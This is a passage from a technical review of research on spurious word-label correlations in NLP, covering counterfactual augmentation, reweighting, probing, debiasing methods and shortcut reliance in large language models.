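| Amazon reviews | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The results on edited reviews are weak evidence, because the same group of workers wrote the edits for training and for testing. The other three test sets are stronger evidence, because BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points on their unedited texts, which mostly weren't about films, and it lost 1.7 points on original film reviews. However, Kaushik and colleagues made this comparison only with small training sets. They had about 17,000 more original reviews, and the advantage might shrink if both models trained on those too.

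For SNLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, which turned about 1,700 pairs into 8,300. This weakened the cues in the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the edited set scored 44.0% on SNLI's test set, compared with 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. When workers edit only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, so its words don't help predict the label. But models trained on the edited data did not do better on other NLI data.

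Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa-base on the same 8,300 counterfactually augmented pairs and on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Training on the augmented pairs gave no better results on MultiNLI than training on the ordinary ones. It gave better results than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone, so the edits helped, but no more than the same number of new pairs. If editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing one, there is no clear reason to pay for edits instead of new pairs.

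One likely reason is that edited examples repeat most of the original text, which gives a model less varied wording to learn from. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 different four-word sequences in the edited set and 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size.

### When edits make a cue stronger

Huang and colleagues also used a test that adds "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis. The addition doesn't change the correct label, but "not" may push a model towards predicting contradiction. This test comes much closer than HANS to testing a single word, although the phrase is unnatural. RoBERTa did worse on it after training on the edited data than after training on ordinary data, or even on the 1,700 original pairs alone.

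Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found the cause in the data. Contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses with a negation, and the edits made it more common still. Where negation is misleading, models trained on this debiased data did worse than models trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. On the test with the added phrase, accuracy was 49.6% with edits and 57.5% without. On ordinary MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, it was 55.7% with edits and 63.3% without.

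Editing can weaken one correlation and strengthen another. To illustrate the weakening, suppose "horror" appears in 70 negative film reviews and 30 positive ones. Workers reverse the opinion in each review but keep the word "horror", so the edited copies include 30 negative and 70 positive reviews. The originals and copies together have 100 of each, so "horror" no longer correlates with either label.

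Editing balances the words that workers leave alone, but it can increase the skew of the words they use to change the label. Suppose "great" appears in 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. Workers delete it when they make the 80 positive reviews negative, keep it when they make the 20 negative reviews positive, and insert it into 60 other negative reviews to make them positive. Across the original and edited reviews, "great" now appears in 160 positive reviews and 20 negative ones, which raises its positive share from 80% to 89%. The same happens to "not" in NLI if workers often insert it to produce a contradiction.

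The edits can also hide useful information. Joshi and He describe a premise about a lady's two children eating pizza. If a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction, every other word, including "two", appears with both labels. A model could learn to rely only on verbs, and then miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

They analysed this with a simple linear model in which some features determine the label and others are spurious. If every edit changes all the real features, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones. If the edits change only some, the unedited real features look spurious too, because they stay the same when the label flips. Under their assumptions, the edited features must carry at least about 77% of the real signal, or the model's error will be larger than if it had been trained without the edits. That threshold would change under other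 assumptions, but editing only some of the real features would still risk increasing the error.

To test this on SNLI, they sorted the edits by type, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type, and tested it on edits of other types.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on changed quantities | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
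| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on one type of edit usually helped with that type and often hurt with others. The largest drop was on negation, from 69.3% to 55.0% after training on insertions. Replaced phrases were the exception, probably because they are a broad category that overlaps with the others.

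Joshi and He found that mixing more types of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI, even with the size of the training set fixed. Adding more edits of the same types helped less. Edited data beat ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. With the full set, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MultiNLI with edits and 73.8% without, while BERT scored almost the same either way (60.2% and 59.7%). The advantage at small sizes is compatible with the gains in sentiment classification, where the training set was also small.

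### How often should an edit change the label?

Gardner and colleagues worked out when edited examples will be free of single-word correlations. Their answer depends on edit sensitivity, the probability that an edit changes the label, measured separately for each word in the edited examples. The simplest case is a task with two labels and a word that the edit leaves in place. If p is the word's positive share in the original data and s is its edit sensitivity, its share in the edited examples is

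p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s

If s is one half, this is one half for any p, so a word with a positive share of 70% ends up at 50%. If s is 1, the same word ends up at 30%, which is just as skewed in the other direction.

Edits also add and remove words, and Gardner and colleagues account for this in their proof. They find that edited data can be unbiased in three cases: if the original data is already unbiased, if every edit reverses the presence of every word, or if edits change the label half the time for each word. Only the third is practical, because the first makes editing unnecessary and the second would produce nonsense.

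The proof assumes that changes to different words and to the label are all independent. Gardner and colleagues say that no human editor could achieve this. If an editor always adds "not" to create a contradiction, the edits can create a correlation even if half of them don't change the label. They therefore treat the result as a guideline and advise dataset builders to check edit sensitivity and word-label correlations throughout the editing process.

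Two datasets that NLP researchers edited by hand showed different patterns of word bias. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the median edit sensitivity (the share of edits that changed the label) was 0.43. Many words in the original questions were skewed towards "yes", but almost none in the edited questions had a statistically detectable skew. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label (a sensitivity of 1.0), and the edited reviews showed about as much skew as the originals.

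This fits the theory, but the BoolQ results fit it less closely than the median suggests. Their mean was 0.35 and their standard deviation 0.27, so many words were far from one half.

The condition also applies only to the edited examples, while Kaushik and colleagues trained on originals and edits together. In that combined set, always changing the label is better for a word that stays in place. A word that appears with one label 70% of the time in the originals and 30% of the time in the edits averages 50%, as "horror" did. Edits that change the label half the time would only bring the average down to 60%. The best edit sensitivity therefore depends on whether the originals stay in the training set, but neither choice fixes the bias in the words that editors use to change the label.

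### Edits written by machines

If the problem is that workers make too few kinds of edit, automatic methods that change more of the text might do better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) rewrites film reviews to have the opposite sentiment, without keeping the changes as small as possible. Adding these rewrites to the training data gave better results than two earlier automatic methods on almost every test. They also beat the crowd workers' edits on most out-of-distribution tests, which suggests that minimal changes aren't essential. Training on the workers' edits still worked better for classifying other human-written edits, perhaps because the training and test texts were so similar.

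These results are for sentiment, where human edits had already helped. In NLI, Román Jaimes used a language model to edit premises. These edits can't add "not" to a hypothesis, which was one of the problems with the workers' edits. But a recurring pattern in how the language model rewrites premises could become a new cue.

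## Does the word bias leave the model, and what does the model learn instead?

A debiased model can get more of the hard examples right and still rely on the same words. Serrano and colleagues weakened thousands of word-label correlations in the training data at once, then tested whether models trained on the changed data still did better on examples where a word appears with its usual label.

### Balancing thousands of words

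They kept every training example and looked for weights that would give every label an equal share of every word's total weight:

(weight of examples with the word and the label) / (weight of all examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

In SNLI, 3,866 words were common enough to include. With three labels, that makes about 11,600 conditions, and probably no set of weights meets them all. The search therefore minimised the sum of the squared deviations. Weights can't be negative and have to add up to 1, so the search adjusted a score s for each example, which could be any number, and a softmax function turned the scores into weights:

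weight(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

Suppose a dataset with two labels has three contradictions, "Nobody is singing", "Nobody is eating" and "Nobody is running", and one entailment, "Almost nobody came". If each contradiction has a score of 0 and the entailment has a score of 1.10, the exponentials of the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 3. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. The entailment then counts three times as much as each contradiction in training, so each label has half the total weight of the examples containing "nobody".

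The table gives the average gap between a label's share of a word's weight and an equal share.

| Dataset | Words | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 |
| MultiNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 |

The result for MultiNLI is odd, because equal weights would have kept its gap at 0.022. The search may have found a poor solution, or it may have reduced a few large gaps while widening many small ones, since it minimised squared gaps and the table gives plain averages. Serrano and colleagues left MultiNLI out of the remaining experiments.

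In the other three datasets, the words with the highest z-statistics became better balanced or stayed about the same. Only two of the 137 words used to test for bias in SNLI clearly went against this pattern.

### The models after balancing

For each reweighted dataset, they fine-tuned three new RoBERTa-large models and trained one LSTM from scratch. Pretraining can't explain any bias in the LSTMs, because even their initial word vectors came from the same training data. The table gives p-values from the permutation test, which checks whether a model's higher accuracy on usual-label examples could be due to chance.

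| Dataset | Model | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RoBERTa-large | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QQP | RoBERTa-large | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| QNLI | RoBERTa-large | 0.0057 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| SNLI | LSTM | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QQP | LSTM | About 10⁻⁶³⁸ | About 10⁻⁷⁶² |
| QNLI | LSTM | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

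All the SNLI and QQP models still show strong evidence of bias. Serrano and colleagues write that the LSTMs' p-values rose after reweighting, but their figures for QQP show a fall, which means stronger evidence of bias. With only one LSTM per dataset and weighting, the fall could be ordinary variation between training runs.

The p-values give a rough estimate of how much the bias shrank, although they are usually a poor guide to its size, because the test words and test examples were the same before and after and validation accuracy changed by only about a point. A p-value of 10⁻²³ corresponds to a difference of about 10 standard errors, and one of 10⁻¹⁴ to a difference of between 7 and 8. Converting all the RoBERTa results this way suggests that the accuracy gap between usual-label and unusual-label examples shrank by roughly a third on both SNLI and QQP. For the LSTM on SNLI, it shrank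 by only about 5%.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in models. Their experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the data were still unbalanced after reweighting. SNLI and QQP still had average gaps of 0.040 and 0.047, about the same as QNLI had at the start. QNLI ended up with by far the smallest gap, and its RoBERTa models no longer showed evidence of bias, although that evidence had been mixed before reweighting.

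### Why so much of the bias remained

Reweighting can give more influence to the 13 SNLI examples that contain "nobody" and are not labelled contradiction, but it can't add variety. The model still trains on far more contradictions containing the word, and Serrano and colleagues suggest that it therefore generalises better to new examples with the usual label. A flexible model can also memorise the 13 examples. Their loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by a large weight changes little.

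Some examples with unusual labels may also be poor examples, like the odd pairings of "favorite" with entailment, and giving them more weight trains the model more heavily on bad labels. Similar examples in the test set would look like bias in the permutation test. Poor examples can't easily explain why the gap shrank after reweighting, but they might account for part of the gap that remained.

Their other explanation is that two-word sequences can remain biased after the weights balance the individual words. In the example with four sentences, the weights balance "nobody", but "nobody is" still appears only in contradictions and "almost nobody" only in the entailment. In SNLI itself, "nobody is" also appears only in contradictions, so no weighting can balance it. A model that learns the phrase will behave much like one that learned the word.

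Reweighting even made two-word sequences less balanced overall. The average gap between their label shares and those of the whole dataset roughly doubled to 0.122 in SNLI, and rose from 0.134 to 0.173 in QNLI and from 0.215 to 0.224 in QQP.

These averages don't show that the new skews favour the same labels as the original word cues. In SNLI, each caption appears as a premise with all three labels, so phrases in premises start out nearly balanced across labels. Reweighting gives those three examples different weights, which skews the phrases in their shared premise towards the label with the largest weight. Part of the increase in SNLI could come from such accidental skews. A direct test of the explanation would check whether phrases containing the biased words, such as "nobody is", account for the models' remaining errors.

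### Is the cue still inside the model?

Permutation tests use only a model's answers. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) examined the model's internal representations. They fine-tuned BERT with ordinary and debiased training, then trained a probe on each model's representations. A probe is a simple classifier, here a linear one, that predicts a property of the input. Their negation probe predicted whether a hypothesis contained any of 27 negative words, such as "no", "nobody" and "cannot". Half of its examples contained one.

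They measured how easily the probe could do this with a ratio called compression:

compression = bits needed without the representations / bits needed with them

Suppose someone has to send the correct yes-or-no answers for 1,000 examples. Without any help, this takes 1,000 bits. If the receiver has the representations and a probe that learns from the answers already sent, the sender has to supply only what the probe can't predict. If that takes 250 bits, compression is 1,000/250 = 4. Unlike accuracy, compression also depends on how few examples the probe needs to learn from, so higher compression means the information is easier to extract.

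The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with product-of-experts training and two related debiasing methods, all of which rely on a weak, biased model. FEVER-Symmetric is a test set on which a model that sees only the claim can do no better than guessing.

| Training data | Compression, ordinary | Compression, debiased | Hard test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
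| SNLI | 3.48 | 4.41 to 5.24 | SNLI-hard | 80.5% | 80.1% to 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2.42 | 2.60 to 2.85 | MultiNLI hard subset | 76.7% | 75.6% to 77.8% |
| FEVER | 2.97 | 3.00 to 3.31 | FEVER-Symmetric | 56.0% | 56.2% to 62.2% |

Negation was easier to extract from every debiased model than from the ordinary one, although some of the differences are tiny. This can't be only because negation often goes with contradiction, which could make it detectable from the model's answer. Mendelson and Belinkov found the same trends when they probed the examples of one label at a time. The models also hadn't simply become better at representing language in general, since nine other probes, for properties such as tense and sentence length, showed little change on average.

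They also report that models with larger gains on the hard tests tended to have more extractable cues. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.76 for six of the seven combinations of dataset and cue, and −0.26 for the other, negation in MultiNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is better evidence than these correlations.

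### Understanding "not good" requires noticing "not"

Mendelson and Belinkov add that more extractable bias isn't necessarily bad, and Joshi and colleagues explain why. A model must represent "not" in some form to tell "not good" from "good", and a probe can detect the word from that representation. Debiasing should therefore make irrelevant cues harder to extract, but not necessary cues, whose effect on the label depends on their context.

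They first tested this on artificial sequences of ten numbers. In one task, the label depended on whether the first two numbers were identical, and the number 2 was an irrelevant cue. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the label, as "not" can. They trained LSTMs on datasets in which the correlation between the 2 and the label ranged from strong to none. As the correlation weakened, the 2 became harder to extract when it was irrelevant, but stayed easy to extract when the task required it.

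For a test on real sentences, they added "!!" to the end of a quarter of MultiNLI's hypotheses and made 90% of those examples neutral. They then measured compression for this irrelevant cue and for two necessary ones. In the table, subsampling removes examples until the cue no longer predicts the label, group DRO focuses training on the group of examples with the highest loss, and debiased focal loss gives less weight to examples that are easy for a bias-only model.

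| Training method | Negation | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

Negation and overlap stayed as easy to extract as before or became easier. Three of the four methods made the irrelevant cue "!!" harder to extract, but a probe could still detect it with at least 97.7% accuracy.

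Debiased focal loss is the exception, possibly because it overcorrects. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label and γ is a setting. Suppose the bias-only model gives neutral 90% and the other labels 5% each when an example contains "!!". If γ is 2, as in most of Mendelson and Belinkov's models, a neutral example gets a weight of 0.01 and any other example about 0.90. Neutral examples make up 90% of those with "!!" but have only 9% of the weight. The punctuation has become a cue against neutral, so representing it still helps the model lower its loss. If γ is 1, neutral examples have 49% of the weight and the cue does not reverse.

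Mendelson and Belinkov found that word overlap became steadily easier to extract as they raised γ from 1 to 4. The models may have been learning how overlap combines with other words. The same arithmetic suggests a less reassuring explanation, that they were learning to treat overlap as a sign of the opposite label. Measuring extractability doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Balancing and erasing the two kinds of cue

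Even perfectly balanced data won't make a model equally accurate with and without a necessary cue. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, with all three labels equally common. The model did poorly on pairs with less than 20% overlap, especially entailments, although overlap and label were uncorrelated in its training data. When they instead trained on label-balanced pairs containing "!!", accuracy was similar with and without the punctuation.

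They attribute the difference to the knowledge that each group requires. "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" because "whole" and "entire" mean the same thing. "He lives in the northern part of Canada" entails "He stays in a cold place" because northern Canada is cold. A model trained only on pairs like the first has had little chance to learn such facts, so its errors on pairs like the second don't prove that it relies on overlap.

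In another experiment, they tried to erase each cue from the representations. Their method trains a linear classifier to detect the cue, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was much harder to detect, and accuracy on pairs with high overlap but no entailment had dropped sharply. Erasing "!!" changed accuracy little. For most of the procedure, erasing negation reduced accuracy less than erasing overlap did, but then accuracy fell suddenly.

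This fits the idea that a model needs the necessary cues, but some of the damage may be incidental. If each round removes one direction, 300 rounds remove nearly a third of the representation's 1,024 dimensions, and some of those probably carried other useful information. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the damage is incidental.

Ordinary training may also leave a model with more information about a necessary cue than it needs. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to give similar representations to examples that share a label but differ in their cues, and different representations to examples that share cues but not a label. They got the information about cues from a small model that relies on simple patterns. On FEVER, compression for negation fell from 2.57 to 2.21, while accuracy rose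 from 56.5% to 63.3% on FEVER-Symmetric and stayed at 87.1% on ordinary FEVER examples. On MultiNLI, compression fell from 2.44 to 1.88 and accuracy on HANS rose from 61.2% to 68.3%.

So better results on hard tests don't require a more extractable cue. But the MultiNLI probe still detected negation 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can succeed with no extractable cue. The training also groups examples by label, which might make every other property harder to extract. Lyu and colleagues probed only for cues, so they can't rule this out.

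### Changing what the model uses

A model can represent a cue without using it. Grunenwald and colleagues give an example in their study of invariant risk minimization, a training method that penalises patterns whose link to the label differs between training sets. They left the pretrained DistilBERT model unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of it. Every version of their classifier therefore received the same representation of a text, yet the versions relied on the cues to very different degrees.

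The method adds a penalty to the loss on each training set:

total = Σ [ loss + λ × (slope of the loss when all outputs are scaled up or down)² ]

Suppose a name agrees with the label in 70% of the first training set's examples and 90% of the second's. A model that assigns 80% probability to the label the name indicates is too confident on the first set and not confident enough on the second. Smaller outputs would reduce its loss on the first set and larger outputs would reduce it on the second, so both slopes are nonzero and add to the penalty. The model can lower the penalty by ignoring the name. The setting λ controls how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy on the training data.

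The method also worked when the spurious cue was gender rather than artificial text inserted by the researchers. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which of two professions a person had from a short biography. People had the gender more typical of their profession in 99% of one training set and 80% of the other, and never in the test set. Across ten pairs of professions, the method raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The researchers had also put wrong labels on a quarter of the training examples to make classifiers more likely to rely on gender, so classifiers trained in the ordinary way might rely on it less in practice.

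Actors' names were harder to handle because a pretrained model may already associate them with good or bad films. The table shows how the penalty affected classifiers that had learned to link Morgan Freeman with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. The two right-hand columns give the percentage-point drop in accuracy when a review contained the misleading name.

| Penalty (λ) | Overall test accuracy | Drop on negative reviews | Drop on positive reviews |
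|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| 25 | 74.0% | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

The strongest penalty has the smallest average drop in accuracy, 4.9 points, but only because a gain on positive reviews partly offsets the drop on negative ones. The model was more accurate on positive reviews when they contained Adam Sandler's name, so it was still using the name, but in the opposite direction. On negative reviews, the name misled the model more than it did at a penalty of 75.

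The best penalty also depended on how common the names were. When names appeared in 10% of training reviews, a penalty of 10 gave the highest overall accuracy. When they appeared in 25%, penalties of 25 and 50 did best. The method doesn't need anyone to label the cue in the training data, but choosing a good penalty requires test reviews in which the name misleads, so a researcher still has to know about the cue in advance.

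### Moving from one cue to another

If a model stops using one cue, it may start using another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by planting two cues in the same data and debiasing against only one. In one task, the model had to recognise synonyms and antonyms in pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". The targeted cue was a word, with "like" replacing "hate" in some entailments and "love" replacing it in some non-entailments. The hidden cue was whether both sentences began with the same phrase, such as "What we think".

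The table shows how often BERT predicted the label associated with a cue, on test examples where the cue did not help predict the correct answer. A model that ignores the cue should predict that label about 50% of the time. The table compares ordinary training with training that gives less weight to examples containing the targeted cue.

| Task | Follows targeted cue | Follows hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
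|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90% → 49% | 75% → 100% | 68% → 67% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 85% → 49% | 64% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Pronouns that need common sense | 92% → 47% | 73% → 100% | 50% → 51% |
| Comparing two numbers | 99% → 50% | 53% → 59% | 95% → 94% |
| Comparing sums | 98% → 50% | 61% → 90% | 83% → 80% |
| Divisibility of sums | 98% → 50% | 69% → 100% | 50% → 50% |

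Product-of-experts training increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks, though it would have seemed successful to anyone who checked only the targeted cue. A method that makes the model less confident on biased examples increased reliance on the hidden cue in only three tasks, but often left the model partly reliant on the targeted cue.

The logic task is the most worrying because the model had learned it almost perfectly, yet still followed the hidden cue 90% of the time when the cue was present. High accuracy on examples without the cue therefore didn't mean that the model would ignore the cue when it appeared. The planted cues were probably more reliable than most word cues in real datasets, and a model might rely less on a weaker hidden cue. Even so, the results are consistent with Serrano and colleagues' concern that a model can still use phrases after single words are balanced.

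### Why hard-test accuracy can rise while bias remains

These results don't contradict the gains on hard tests, partly because a bias can shrink a great deal and still be easy to detect. For example, Wu and colleagues' debiased version of SNLI cut BERT-base's accuracy gap between easy and hard examples from 15 points to 8. But SNLI's test set has almost 10,000 examples, so a permutation test on the remaining gap would still give a p-value below 10⁻²⁵.

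The interventions also differ. Serrano and colleagues changed only the weights of existing examples, while Wu and colleagues added hundreds of thousands of new ones, which can show a model more varied uses of a word. Product-of-experts training changes how much the model gains from repeating a weak classifier's guesses. Such a classifier relies heavily on words. Mathew found that single words and negations could predict with over 78% accuracy whether a hypothesis-only classifier would be confident about an example, although the study does not report the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer.

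Probes measure whether a model's representation still encodes a cue, which accuracy on hard examples does not show. Lyu and colleagues argue that the usual debiasing methods change how strongly a model connects a cue to a label but leave the cue in the representation. A model can learn that "not" is weaker evidence for contradiction, and so get more hard examples right, while encoding "not" as clearly as before.

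### Telling meaning from a new cue

A model that understands "not" should use it correctly even in combinations missing from the training data, such as "not very good" in Schwartz and Stanovsky's example. A test of this should keep the other words and the grammar familiar. Otherwise, the model may fail for reasons unrelated to "not", as may have happened with the passives in HANS.

Accuracy should also rise on unusual-label examples without falling much on usual-label ones, because a model that had learned what the word does would do well on both. A model that only predicts "contradiction" less often when the input contains "not" will gain accuracy on the unusual-label examples but lose it on the usual-label ones.

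It also matters which other cues the model uses after debiasing. To find these cues, researchers can repeat their tests for two-word sequences, sentence length and word overlap, or plant a second cue that the debiasing method doesn't target, as Ravichander and colleagues did. These tests can't cover every possible cue, but they would show whether a model has switched from one known cue to another.

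Debiasing can pass a test of this kind if the model can learn the task. In a version of the number-comparison task with only one planted cue, reweighting reduced the rate at which BERT followed the cue from 89% to 50% and raised its accuracy on examples without the cue from 86.7% to 95.5%. On the pronoun task, the same method also removed the reliance on the cue, but the model learned almost nothing in its place, and accuracy rose only from 50.3% to 51.6%, which is close to guessing.

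## Do large language models rely on word-label correlations too?

Most of the classic experiments fine-tuned BERT or a similarly small model on one labelled dataset, and the model learned that dataset's cues. People rarely use large language models this way. They usually describe the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model answers without further training. Developers also fine-tune large models, but often on many tasks at once. Words can still bias a model towards a label in each of these settings, but the correlation may not come from a benchmark's training set.

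### Word bias without a training set

One possible source is the benchmark itself, if the pretraining text contains copies of it. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, trained two Llama-style models from scratch and checked how much of each NLI test example also appeared in the pretraining data. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI did, probably because their premises come from public sources, but the overlap had almost no effect on scores. Memorised test answers are therefore an unlikely explanation, though labelled training examples in the pretraining data could still have taught the models some cues.

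Ordinary text can also create word bias. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, classify random words as "hate" or "neutral". The model favored neither label when the words came from general English, but gave "hate" a probability of 95% when they came from a set of tweets for testing hate-speech detection. Only about half of those tweets are hateful, so their vocabulary doesn't justify that much confidence. Fei and colleagues attribute the bias to associations the model learned in pretraining between words and the names of the labels.

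Their correction divides the model's probability for each label by its average probability for random words from the same dataset:

adjusted score(label) = p(label | text) / average p(label | random words)

Suppose the model gives a tweet 90% for "hate" and 10% for "neutral". The adjusted scores are 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95 for "hate" and 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 for "neutral", so the answer changes to "neutral". Without examples in the prompt, the correction raised average F1 on three Twitter datasets from 56.0 to 65.9 for GPT-J and from 51.5 to 61.4 for GPT-3. Both models are more than five years old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but newer models also learn word associations from ordinary text.

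In NLI, pretraining can produce a bias similar to relying on the hypothesis alone. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found that models tend to label a hypothesis as entailed if they have memorized it as a true statement, regardless of the premise. They also use word frequency. "Sprint" entails "run", and general words like "run" are usually more common than specific ones, so frequency often predicts the direction of entailment.

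Word associations can also override a negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, one with a negation and one without, and compared the models' scores for two possible endings. Accuracy was 92% to 97% without the negation and 45% to 58% with it, where guessing would give 50%. For "An animal that cannot fly is a", a typical wrong answer was "bird".

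The negation has too little effect here, which is nearly the opposite of the bias in fine-tuned NLI models, which give "not" too much weight. It shifted the odds towards the correct ending in at least 95% of the pairs, but often not far enough. When Zhou and colleagues stopped attention in the later layers from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy on the negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. They chose the best layer for each model on the same sentences, so those gains may be slightly overstated.

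### Adding "not" to the hypothesis

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to the ones for fine-tuned models. They added phrases such as "and green is not red" to 3,000 MultiNLI hypotheses without changing the labels. In another version, they repeated phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", five times in various positions. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with four kinds of prompt.

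| Prompt | Original | Negation added | Other phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 85.6% | 54.3% | 67.4% |
| Three examples, direct answer | 83.9% | 49.7% | 69.7% |
| No examples, step-by-step reasoning | 81.3% | 58.3% | 75.2% |
| Examples with step-by-step reasoning | 83.0% | 67.3% | 74.7% |

The added negation lowered accuracy by 31 points with the simplest prompt. But adding phrases without a negation lowered it by 18 points, so much of the effect probably comes from adding irrelevant text. The two versions also differ in the number and position of the phrases, so the remaining 13 points don't isolate the effect of "not". A better comparison would add a single phrase without a negation in the same place.

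The labels are debatable too. A premise about quotations from a book doesn't state that green is not red, so a strict reader might label the example "neutral" instead of "entailment". The errors would show reliance on "not" only if most of them were wrong predictions of contradiction, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so its 54.3% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how current models perform. Step-by-step reasoning, which many newer models do without being asked, reduced the drop from 31 points to 23 without examples and to 16 with them.

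### Changing a patient's gender

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) used an ordinary word as the cue rather than an artificial phrase. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, and changed only the word for the patient's gender. Gender shouldn't affect these diagnoses once the clinical evidence is fixed, but the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. Because the summaries stayed the same, the stated gender may sometimes have contradicted a pronoun in the text. Some changed answers could come from that conflict rather than from a link between gender and disease.

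Their method corrects answers without retraining the model or identifying the cue. It converts the internal values at each layer into scores for "yes" and "no", and calls the difference between them the margin. It then compares the margin at an early layer with the margin at the last one:

- If both layers favour the same answer and the margin has grown by more than a threshold, the method pushes the model further towards that answer.
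- If both favour "yes" but the margin has grown less than that, it pushes towards "no".
- In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone.

The size of the push is 2 × α × the early margin, where α is a setting. Suppose the early margin is 1 in favour of "yes", the final margin is 1.5, the threshold is 2 and α is 1. The margin has grown by only 0.5, so the method subtracts 2 from the final margin. The result is −0.5, which means "no".

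The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. The reported rates and net gains imply that the model was already right about 87% of the time. In about 17,000 answers, the method therefore produced roughly 390 corrections and 190 new errors, raising overall accuracy by just over one percentage point.

The effect on the gender cue was larger. The share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. Asking the model to reason step by step, which had helped GPT-4, did not solve the problem here. It corrected 35.7% of the model's errors but made 47.5% of its correct answers wrong.

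### Examples in the prompt

The solved examples in a prompt can create a word-label correlation. Suppose a prompt contains four labelled film reviews, and only the two positive ones end in "water". A model could follow the pattern that favourable reviews are positive or the pattern that reviews ending in "water" are positive. If the next review is unfavourable but ends in "water", the first pattern gives a negative label and the second a positive one.

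Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested GPT-2 and OPT models with four examples per prompt. They planted a cue, either a word or a neutral sentence, in the examples with one label, then added the same cue to test texts with the other label. OPT-13B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 96.0% to 75.4% with the word and to 62.3% with the sentence. Adding the cue only to the test text changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so planting it in the examples caused most of the drop.

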